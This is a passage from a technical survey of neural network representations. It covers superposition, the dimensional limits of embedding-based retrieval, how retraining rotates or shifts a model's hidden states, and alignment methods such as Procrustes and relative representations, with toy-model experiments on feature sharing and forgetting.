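Networks also have to combine features into new ones, which takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies layers whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. One task is to compute many ANDs of features, such as "written in French and mentions a dog".

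In the basic version of the construction, a random group of neurons computes each AND, and the groups overlap. Each active input adds 1 to every neuron in the group, and each neuron then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If both inputs are active, each neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is active, it outputs 0, and if neither is, the ReLU turns −1 into 0. Neurons shared with other groups add noise, which the network removes by averaging over the group and applying a threshold.

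Adler and Shavit derive the minimum network size by counting. A network that can put N features into any new order needs a different setting of its weights for each of the N! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits. For a million features, this is 18.5 million bits. A network with a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need at least 1,520 neurons to hold them. Vompa's formula gives the width needed just to store the features, with two active at once and the same tolerances as before.

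| Features | Dimensions that suffice to store them | Neurons needed to reorder them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 | 1,520 |
| 1 billion | 420 | 59,600 |

The bound applies to a design that must handle every order of the outputs, with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight. A network built for one particular order could be much smaller. The bound is also weaker if the order doesn't matter. The full construction for ANDs comes close to the minimum, but only with very few active inputs, since each additional active input more than doubles its width.

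With discrete symbols, a lookup table that gives each identifier its new position also needs 18.5 million bits, because the count does not depend on how the system works.

Li and colleagues reach much smaller widths for ANDs because they count only the stored vector and give each AND its own readout unit. When k is very small compared with the number of features m, the dimensions needed to read every pairwise AND are a multiple of k log m. With a fixed threshold, the multiple is 8 if every output must be right with high probability and 16 if the expected number of errors must approach zero. Choosing the best threshold lowers these to 2 and 4. The second criterion requires more dimensions because ANDs that share a feature tend to fail together, so one rare input can produce many errors.

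### Discrete codes under the same accounting

A local code holds only d concepts in d units, but they can all be recovered perfectly even when all are active. It is therefore hard to improve on when many concepts are active at once. By contrast, a linear readout from 1,000 dimensions can explain at most 10% of the variance of 10,000 uncorrelated features with equal variance.

Discrete codes can represent far more concepts if each code combines several symbols. With four slots, 256 possible values per slot and one unit per value, 4 × 256 = 1,024 units provide 256⁴ codes, or about 4.3 billion. But the codes now share units. If the network stores 12-200-7-45 and 90-3-61-150 together by switching on the units for both, each slot has two active values. The active units then fit 2⁴ = 16 codes, including 12-3-7-150, although only two were stored. The same confusion arises with "John loves Mary and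 Bill hates Sally" when each concept is merged with its role.

One solution is to give each stored item its own four slots, which takes 2,048 units for two items. Another is to leave most codes unused. Assigning codes at random to a million concepts uses only about one code in 4,300. A decoder with the list of assigned codes can reject most wrong candidates, leaving only about one pair in 300 ambiguous. But with ten concepts stored together, there are up to 10,000 candidates, and about two of the wrong ones will be on the list. This resembles sparse recovery from vectors, which also relies on a known list and on few concepts being active.

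Discrete codes can be more compact. Four slots of 256 values carry 32 bits, so 32 on-off units could hold any one of the same 4.3 billion codes at a time. Vompa notes that an error in a stored index number can make it point to something unrelated, whereas a small error in a vector shifts the reading only slightly. For example, flipping the first binary digit of 1,000 turns it into 488. Index codes are also hard to learn with the usual training method, which adjusts weights in small steps and needs the error to change gradually.

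### What a code without overlap loses

As with "motel" and "hotel", a local code loses all graded similarity, so "Monday" is exactly as far from "Tuesday" as from "debt".

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for overlap. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related. In the paper's example, rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Rock has a dot product of −0.5 with paper and with scissors, but 0 with heads, so the overlaps show which concepts belong to the same game. Giving each of the five concepts its own unit would remove the interference, but would also remove this information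 about how they are grouped.

The example is a drawing, not a measurement of a trained network, but it shows why removing all overlap is a poor goal. A system with separate symbols can store relations elsewhere, such as in a hierarchy or a table of related terms, but a person or program has to supply them. Slot codes can also express similarity by giving related concepts some of the same values, but this brings overlap back.

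### Which search results one vector can return

Many search systems turn each document and each query into a single embedding and return the k documents whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many dimensions such a system needs so that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. They assume vectors of length 1 and require every document in the set to score higher than every other document by at least a fixed amount.

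The proof shows that if the gap is 0.2, two queries with different answers must be at least 0.2 apart, so balls of radius 0.1 around the queries do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1.1, which in d dimensions has 11ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so the system can return at most 11ᵈ different sets. With a million documents, returning every possible set of k documents requires at least 12 dimensions for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Weller and colleagues compare these figures with web-scale search, which mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

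The figures for large k are misleading, because no number of dimensions would achieve that gap. The gap cannot exceed the distance between the average of the chosen documents and the average of the rest. Across all sets of k documents from a large collection, that distance is typically no more than about 1/√k. For k = 100 this is 0.1, half the required gap. Bangachev (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, confirms that the best possible gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. A number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents, is necessary and sufficient to achieve it.

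If no minimum gap between scores is required, the limit almost disappears. According to *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of k documents, however large the collection. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes the classical construction behind such results, which places the documents along a curve. For k = 1, document number t has the vector (t, t²). The query (6, −1) gives documents 2, 3 and 4 the scores 8, 9 and 8, so document 3 ranks first, and a similar query exists for every other document. But in a collection of a million, the query for the last document gives it a score of a trillion and the runner-up a trillion minus one. Ordinary rounding would erase that difference, so the practical limit comes from the precision of the scores as well as the number of dimensions.

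Weller and colleagues also adjusted document and query vectors directly to fit the right answers, without using any text. Extrapolating from small runs, they estimated that for pairs of documents, 4,096 dimensions could handle about 250 million documents. This estimate depends on the training objective, since Bangachev found that a different one succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

LIMIT, a test for real models, has 50,000 short documents describing what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding models put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and all the queries together, answered every query correctly.

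The number of dimensions cannot explain why the embedding models failed on the small version of LIMIT, because they had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions and directly fitted vectors solved it with 12. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that later studies attribute the difficulty of LIMIT mainly to other causes, such as failures of learning. It also finds that, on realistic search tests, embedding models often perform far below what the geometry allows. The mathematical limit is real, but LIMIT is weak evidence that current systems have reached it.

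BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. In effect, it gives each word its own dimension, so different words do not overlap. Weller and colleagues then took the small version of LIMIT and replaced the items in its documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and ended up below the scores of most of the embedding models. The score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

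## Why retraining can move a concept

A network computes its output by combining hidden states with weights, and many different pairs of hidden states and weights give the same output. Retraining can therefore change every number in a concept's direction without changing any prediction.

### Rotations that leave the output unchanged

Suppose a network reads the hidden state (2, 1) with the weights (3, 4), which gives an output of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees turns them into (−1, 2) and (−4, 3), and the output is still (−1) × (−4) + 2 × 3 = 10. Doubling the first number of the original hidden state and halving the first weight also gives 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 4 = 10. In general, any invertible linear map of the hidden states leaves the output unchanged if the weights that read them change to compensate.

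All these versions have the same training loss, so the loss does not favour any orientation. Random starting weights drawn from a bell curve, a common choice, do not favour one either. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore produce embeddings that are rotated relative to each other. The table shows what a 90-degree rotation does to three concepts.

| Concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
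| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

After retraining rotates the vectors, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" is still 0.8, but the cosine between each concept's old and new vectors is 0. A program that compared the new vector for "car" with its stored old vectors would find a perfect match with "cat".

Fine-tuning changes the old weights in small steps, so a sudden rotation is unlikely, but training doesn't penalise slow movement that leaves the loss unchanged. Something similar happens in brains. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings in which single neurons gradually changed what they responded to while the animals' behaviour stayed the same. The information in large groups of neurons often stayed comparatively stable.

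### Finding the rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that brings the old vectors as close as possible to the new ones. It needs a list of items with known vectors in both models. If item i has the old vector xᵢ and the new vector yᵢ, the method looks for the matrix R that minimises

Σ ‖R xᵢ − yᵢ‖², where R is a rotation or reflection.

The solution is R = U Vᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition M = U S Vᵀ of the matrix M = Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ. U and V are rotations or reflections, and S only stretches along the axes. For the three concepts above, M has the rows (−0.48, −1.36) and (1.64, 0.48), so R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is exactly the 90-degree rotation.

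Now suppose retraining moves only "dog", from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), and leaves "cat" and "car" in place. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" falls from 0.8 to 0. Rotations and reflections preserve every cosine, so they cannot undo this change. No other linear map can undo it either, so the change is relational drift.

Procrustes alignment still returns a rotation of about 17 degrees. This rotation leaves "dog" 36 degrees from its new position and puts "cat" and "car" 17 degrees away from theirs. An engineer who judged drift by these errors would wrongly conclude that all three concepts had moved. Fitting the rotation to many items, most of them stable, reduces the problem.

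### What narrows the freedom

Activation functions such as the ReLU remove most of this freedom, because applying one before a rotation can give a different result from applying it after. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (0, 1). Rotating first gives (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that a function applied to each number separately gives the same result before or after every rotation only if it is linear. The proof concerns the rules that update weights, but the same algebra applies to activation functions.

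Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping the incoming and outgoing connections of two neurons changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ equivalent orderings. So even a network that gives "cat" its own neuron can use neuron 3 in one training run and neuron 871 in the next, in which case the cosine between the two directions is 0.

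Transformer layers pass information through the residual stream, a large hidden state with no activation function of its own. Each layer normalises this state, then reads it and adds to it through linear maps. When normalisation only divides the state by its length, the linear maps can compensate for a rotation of the space, leaving the model's output unchanged, but not for uneven stretching. LayerNorm, a common variant, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which gives one direction a special role.

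Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a language model with 200 million weights that normalised by length alone. They rotated every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream, and the loss barely changed. Yet training did not produce a random orientation. In a typical layer of their standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, whereas a random orientation would have spread them over many coordinates.

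One suspected cause of the preferred coordinates is Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in most language models. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's own gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In a simplified version that keeps only the sign of each number, the gradient (3, 4) produces the step (1, 1), which points 8 degrees away from the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is (1, 0), which points in the gradient's direction. The path training takes therefore depends on the axes. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that in a small language model the preferred coordinates disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

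Singh initialized copies of a transformer with weights that computed exactly the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their attention matrices differed by 56% by the end of training. Some evidence suggests that the preferred axes also help training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the weights, although some structured rotations did no harm.

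The Adam optimizer makes some axes special, but it doesn't determine which feature goes on which axis. Singh notes that Adam treats coordinates exactly the same if they are reordered or their signs are flipped, so retraining with a new random seed can still put "cat" somewhere else in the embedding space.

### When equal predictions force agreement

Roeder and colleagues work out how different the last hidden states of two models can be when the models make the same predictions. Their result covers models that choose among labels, including GPT-style language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The proof has four steps.

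1. For an input x, the model has a last hidden state f(x). Each label y has an output vector g(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).
2. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of labels A and B is therefore f(x) · (g(A) − g(B)).
3. If two models give the same probabilities, these dot products are the same in both.
4. In M dimensions, M such differences in independent directions determine f(x) completely. One model's hidden states are therefore a linear map of the other's.

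Two models with three labels and two-dimensional hidden states can give the same probabilities from different hidden states. In the first model, g(A) − g(C) is (1, 0) and g(B) − g(C) is (0, 1), so the hidden state (2, 1) makes A about 7.4 times as likely as C, and B about 2.7 times as likely as C. In the second model, the differences are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Only the hidden state (−1, 2) gives the same dot products, 2 and 1, and therefore the same probabilities. It is the first state rotated by 90 degrees.

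The theorem assumes that the two models make identical predictions, that both have M dimensions, and that there are at least M + 1 labels with suitably varied output vectors. Language models easily meet the last condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Both models must also use the same labels, so a vocabulary fixed outside the network makes their hidden states comparable.

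Agreement up to a linear map is also weaker than agreement up to a rotation, because a linear map can change the cosines between vectors. For example, tripling the second coordinate of every vector reduces the cosine between "cat" and "dog" from 0.8 to 0.41. This is still coordinate drift, because a linear map undoes it, but a search that ranks items by cosine could return different results for two models that make identical predictions.

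Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. After fitting the best linear maps between models, they found that the last layers correlated more strongly than three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the requirements of equal dimensions and varied output vectors. The agreement then holds only for the part of the hidden state that affects the prediction. If every output vector has a 0 in the third position, the third number in the hidden state can be anything without changing the prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that this matters when a model feeds its hidden states back to itself, because good word predictions can leave the part that doesn't affect them uncontrolled.

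The requirement of identical predictions is harder to relax. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make almost the same predictions even though no linear map relates their hidden states. They measure the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which matches the usual training loss and gives little weight to unlikely labels. When a model assigns nearly all the probability to "truck", ranking "ship" or "horse" second barely affects the divergence, so the hidden states can place trucks near either ships or horses. In a constructed pair of models, lengthening the output vectors reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the hidden states stayed at about 0.001.

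Such rearrangements also occur in practice. Two image classifiers with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, placed trucks between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. This is an extreme case of relational drift, because the classifiers had only two hidden dimensions for ten classes, so most classes had just two neighbours. Their predictions also differed considerably. In tests on artificial data, wider networks agreed more.

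*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models have nearly linearly related hidden states if their logits, the raw scores they turn into probabilities, are close enough. This is a stricter condition than a small KL divergence, which implies close logits only if no probability is very small. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the paper's upper bound on the squared logit distance is at least 23 million times the divergence, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

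*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that representations in earlier layers agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error. The error grows the more the rest of the network stretches or compresses distances, which is difficult to test. In two runs of a small language model, Pythia-160M, the average mismatch was 22% of the space's diameter after the best reordering of coordinates, 15% after the best rotation and scaling, and 13% after the best linear map. Even the best linear map removed less than half of the mismatch left after reordering.

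None of these theorems implies that a concept should keep the same representation when the training data change. If people start to use "sus" differently, a model has to represent the word differently to predict well.

### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) choose a set of anchor items and describe every other item by its cosine with each anchor, so they don't need to find a rotation. With "dog" and "car" as anchors, "cat" is (0.8, 0) both before and after the 90-degree rotation.

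These relative representations are also unchanged by reflection and uniform scaling. They change if the whole space shifts, so the vectors need centring first. They also change if one axis stretches, which the theorem of Roeder and colleagues allows. Whitening rescales a space so that it varies equally in all directions, which reduces any linear map to a rotation, as Nelson and colleagues note. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) adds whitening to the method.

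Relational drift remains, and when an anchor moves, the descriptions of concepts that have not moved can change too. If only the anchor "dog" moves to (0, 1), the description of "cat" changes from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0).

Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word embeddings, word2vec and FastText, on about 20,000 words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 for the original embeddings and 0.86 for relative ones, which describe each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words. With the relative embeddings, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word, but the lists of its ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 34 to 39%. The two sets were trained on different texts, so part of this mismatch probably reflects real differences in how they relate words.

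They also trained classifiers on one language model's vectors, then applied the classifiers to another model's vectors without further training. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Task | Ordinary vectors, same model | Ordinary vectors, swapped | Relative vectors, same model | Relative vectors, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 92 | 21 | 88 | 76 |
| Topic of an article | 99 | 7 | 97 | 80 |
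| Star rating of a review | 55 | 19 | 49 | 33 |

Relative vectors recovered most of the performance lost in the swap in the first two tasks and less of it in the third. They slightly reduced performance when there was no swap. Scores for article topics also varied widely between runs.

The method requires knowing which anchor in one space matches which anchor in the other, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls a data correspondence. Both models can receive the same texts, or each can receive a translation of them. Laakso and Cottrell likewise needed a shared list of items for their colour samples.

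### Renumbered codebooks

The entries of a discrete codebook can also be renumbered without changing the output, as long as the rest of the network uses the new numbers. A codebook with 256 entries has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ equivalent numberings. If retraining changes the numbering, a file that stored "cat" as entry 2 may now point to "debt". Nelson and colleagues describe a similar limit for vectors. Independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the data vary independently, can remove much of the freedom to rotate the axes, but it cannot determine their order or signs.

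Renumbering is easy to undo if the same items have been encoded before and after retraining. An engineer can count the items that each old entry shares with each new entry, then pair the entries to maximise the total number of shared items. Procrustes alignment similarly undoes rotations of dense embeddings.

Pairing fails when the groups themselves change. Suppose four items lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the codebook has two entries. The entries (1, 0) and (−1, 0) group the items into right and left, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) group them into top and bottom. Every item is a distance of 1 from its entry in both codebooks, so the codebooks are equally accurate, but renumbering the entries cannot turn one grouping into the other. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that accurate reconstruction does not show that a method has learned the right list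 of feature directions.

Items near a boundary can also change entry when the codebook stays the same. With the entries 1 = (1, 0) and 3 = (0.8, 0.6), an item at (0.95, 0.31) belongs to entry 1, but at (0.94, 0.32) it belongs to entry 3. This shift of 0.014 hardly affects a cosine, but it changes the symbol. An item can move about 18 times as far, from (1, 0) to (0.97, 0.25), and keep entry 1. Rounding to the nearest entry therefore hides small changes away from a boundary and magnifies them close to one. Moschella and colleagues suggest this kind of quantisation to make representations insensitive to small distortions, and it can do that for most items if the entries stay fixed.

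Codes with several slots are more likely to change under retraining. If each of four slots keeps its value for 95% of items, and the slots change independently, about 81% of items keep their whole code.

### Fixing labels and fixing directions

Using discrete symbols does not by itself keep a concept stable. A published list, such as the one that assigns E11 to type 2 diabetes, prevents renumbering, but it doesn't fix how a program applies the codes. If a hospital retrains a model that reads doctors' notes and assigns codes, a borderline note that used to receive E11 may now receive E10, the code for type 1, because retraining can move the boundary between the two codes.

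Dense vectors can also be fixed from outside, most simply by freezing the encoder, the network that turns items into vectors. The same text then always produces the same vector, and an organisation could publish the weights in a signed file, as Stakelum does with a lexicon. But a frozen encoder cannot learn new uses of words or benefit from better training methods. Freezing the model that assigns disease codes would have the same drawback.

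A less restrictive option is to freeze only the output vectors and retrain the rest. In the theorem on equal predictions, the output vectors alone determine the linear map between two models, which Nielsen and colleagues state explicitly in their version. If both models share output vectors, the map leaves every vector unchanged. In the example with three labels, a second model restricted to the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also have to place the input at (2, 1).

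When the old and new models' outputs agree only approximately, how far the hidden state moves depends on the output vectors. If the differences between output vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a change of 0.1 in one log-ratio moves the hidden state by 0.1. If the differences are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are nearly parallel, the same change in the second log-ratio moves it by 1. Training the new model to match the old one's logits should help. Nielsen and colleagues found that image models trained this way were better at preserving concepts that a linear probe could read than models trained to match probabilities.

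Engineers can also use anchors as training targets by adding a penalty for moving them away from their old vectors. Related methods are used when replacing a search system's embedding model. The penalty keeps the anchors near their old vectors, but items between them can still move, because a network can bend the space as well as rotate it.

A frozen vector for "diabetes" fixes how similar diabetes is to every other concept in the same space, and new evidence can show that those similarities are wrong. The ICD-10 code E11 is an arbitrary string, so no discovery about diabetes can make it inaccurate.

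## Experiments on small networks

Researchers have no list of a language model's features, so they cannot directly check whether the features overlap or change under retraining. They therefore train small networks on artificial data whose features they chose.

### When features begin to share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed an experiment that several later studies adapted. Each input is a list of feature strengths. A feature has strength 0 with a chosen probability, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter hidden state h, then tries to reconstruct it as x′:

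h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the network recovers the feature along the same direction. The vector b holds an adjustable constant for each feature, and a negative constant removes small amounts of interference. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

One network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the network stored the five most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however rare the features were.

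Elhage and colleagues located the switch with two features and one dimension. The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other, or it can store them as +1 and −1. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average gives an average loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). If b is zero, sharing the dimension causes loss only when both features are active, and the average loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 57% for equally important features and 16% if the second is a tenth as important. The change from one arrangement to the other was also abrupt in the trained networks.

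Shi and colleagues describe another outcome for networks without the constants b. When both features are important and often active, they can take the same direction, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features' directions formed regular shapes. To measure each feature's share of a dimension, Elhage and colleagues divided the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including itself, onto its direction. In a triangle of unit vectors, a feature contributes 1 to that sum and the other two contribute 0.25 each, so its share is 1/1.5 = 2/3.

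| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Separate shapes were orthogonal, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. Five features, each active 5% of the time, formed a pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs of opposite directions. A change in how often one concept occurs can therefore change the directions that represent other concepts. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their model.

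*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats these shares as capacity, the total of which cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. In a simplified model, sharing can be optimal only if a feature's kurtosis, the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square, exceeds 3. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it must be active on less than a third of inputs. The threshold for sharing depends on the network's activation function and on how feature strengths vary, as well as on rarity.

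### Sharing without a shortage of room

Features can also share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues (*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, 2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, random weights connect every feature slightly to every neuron. If training favours hidden states with few active neurons, each feature tends to settle on the neuron where it started strongest. Two features that by chance start strongest on the same neuron can therefore end up sharing it.

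With 256 features and 256 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about 128 pairs should collide. In about half of these, the two features have weights of opposite sign, so each pushes the other's output below zero, where the ReLU removes the error. This leaves no error for training to reduce, so it does not push these 64 or so pairs apart. With 4,096 neurons, the estimate falls from 64 such pairs to 4. Simulations came close to these predictions.

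The estimate assumes that two features never occur together. If they did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues identify neural noise as another cause of incidental sharing, besides penalties on activity. Making a layer wider therefore does not guarantee that each concept gets its own neuron. Since the random starting weights determine which features share a neuron, retraining with a new seed can produce different pairs.

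### Overlap and model size

Large language models make fewer errors as they grow, and the improvement follows a regular curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose superposition as part of the explanation. They adapted the experiment of Elhage and colleagues, using weight decay to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. Weight decay normally shrinks weights a little at each training step. With strong decay, the network represented only the most frequent features. Negative decay, which pulled the length of every direction towards 1, made it represent all of them.

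The networks had up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. With little superposition, the loss came mainly from dropped features, so it depended on how common those were. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the ideal loss is proportional to 1/m^0.2, where m is the width (the number of dimensions), so doubling the width removes only 13% of the loss. With strong superposition, doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of frequency patterns, because the loss came from interference and the average squared overlap between well-spread directions is about 1/m. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower loss.

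Liu and colleagues studied language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They found that the size-dependent part of the loss was proportional to 1/m^0.91, where m is the model's width and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width would reduce this part of the loss by about 47%. The models have one output vector per token, and the average squared overlap between these vectors also fell roughly as 1/m.

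This agreement is suggestive but does not establish the cause. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement of output vectors shows only that they are well spread. Wider models also tend to have more layers, so Liu and colleagues must assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. A stronger test would be to change the interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

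The result for artificial data is firmer. At a fixed width, removing the overlap between concepts meant losing the rarer ones, which reduced accuracy more than interference from the overlap did.

### Why new learning erases old learning

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. It happens as the network's weights change over time, unlike the interference between features read from a single hidden state.

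In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number 1, such as 1 + 5, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number 2. After one round of the new problems, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse.

Training a network on a new item can change its answers to old ones because each weight contributes to many answers. Suppose a network's output is the dot product of its weights with the hidden state. An old item has the hidden state (0.8, 0.6), and the weights (0.8, 0.6) give it the correct output of 1. A new item has the hidden state (1, 0) and should have an output of 0, but these weights give 0.8. Training corrects this by subtracting 0.8 × (1, 0), which leaves the weights (0, 0.6). The new item's output is now 0, but the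 old item's has fallen from 1 to 0.36.

For hidden states of length 1, the change in the old output equals the change in the new output times the cosine between the two states, here −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. Orthogonal states would have prevented the damage, but also the generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas. Forgetting can be avoided even when the states overlap. The weights (0, 1.67) give the right output for both items, and a network trained on the items in alternation approaches these weights. Replay applies this idea by mixing stored old examples into the training on new ones.

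### Overlap, strength and forgetting

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, investigated whether overlapping features are more likely to fade when a network learns tasks in sequence. Their artificial data are built from 50 features with strengths between 0 and 1. A random network with fixed weights turns these features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a second fixed network uses the same features to assign one of 25 classes. The network under study receives only the signal, compresses it into a few numbers (9 in one setting and 5 in another), and predicts the class. Each task uses its own group of features, and training includes replay.

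The generator never changes, so Wasilewski and colleagues could produce the signal for a single feature at any point in training and record its hidden state. They defined three quantities for each feature.

- Representation strength is the length of that hidden state.
- Superposition strength is the sum of the other features' squared projections onto its direction.
- Retention is the rate at which representation strength changes. A negative value means that the feature is fading.

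They then varied how many features were active at once and fitted equations to predict retention from representation strength, superposition strength and the time since the feature first appeared. The candidate equations contained powers and products of these quantities up to the tenth degree.

When fewer features were active at once, their directions overlapped more. Superposition dropped briefly at the start of each task and then rose again. The features that faded fastest were weakly represented and had high overlap. Overlap did much less harm to strongly represented features, and in places the fitted equation linked more overlap to slightly better retention. Features were most fragile soon after they first appeared. The signs of the main effects were stable between runs but the fitted coefficients varied, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their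 size.

Wasilewski and colleagues also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a task's hidden states spread. It is 2 when two directions carry equal weight and 1.4 when they carry 90% and 10%. Tasks with fewer active features had a higher effective rank, meaning that the network used more of its space, even though the individual features overlapped more.

Retention measures only the length of a feature's vector, so a feature could rotate by 90 degrees and still appear perfectly retained. Wasilewski and colleagues plan to add a measure of direction and to test how retention relates to the network's accuracy. Superposition strength also depends on length. If the vectors of all other features double in length, a feature's superposition strength quadruples even though no angle has changed, so part of its rise during training may reflect longer vectors.

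### Stable answers from moving hidden states

van der Veldt and colleagues define representational drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task while its performance on that task stays the same. If performance changes too, they call it learning or forgetting. They predicted that drift would occur under methods that prevent forgetting without holding the weights in place.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested this in two kinds of network. The first was a recurrent network, which updates its hidden state at each time step. It had 256 hidden units and learned 18 tasks one after another, such as responding towards a stimulus or away from it. After it learned each task, Si and Qin presented it with the same trials from the first task and recorded its hidden states.

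Without replay, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. Replaying 300 stored trials from each earlier task kept accuracy at 0.95 or higher in almost every case. But the correlation between early and late activity on the same trials still fell steadily, reaching 0.59 between the first and last stages of training. Each unit's average activity changed less (correlation 0.63) than the timing of its activity within a trial (0.43).

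The network has only 33 output units, so many directions in its hidden state barely affect the output. Replay keeps adjusting the output weights to changes along the other directions. A search index or probe built from the old hidden states is not adjusted in this way, so it can fail while the network's accuracy stays high.

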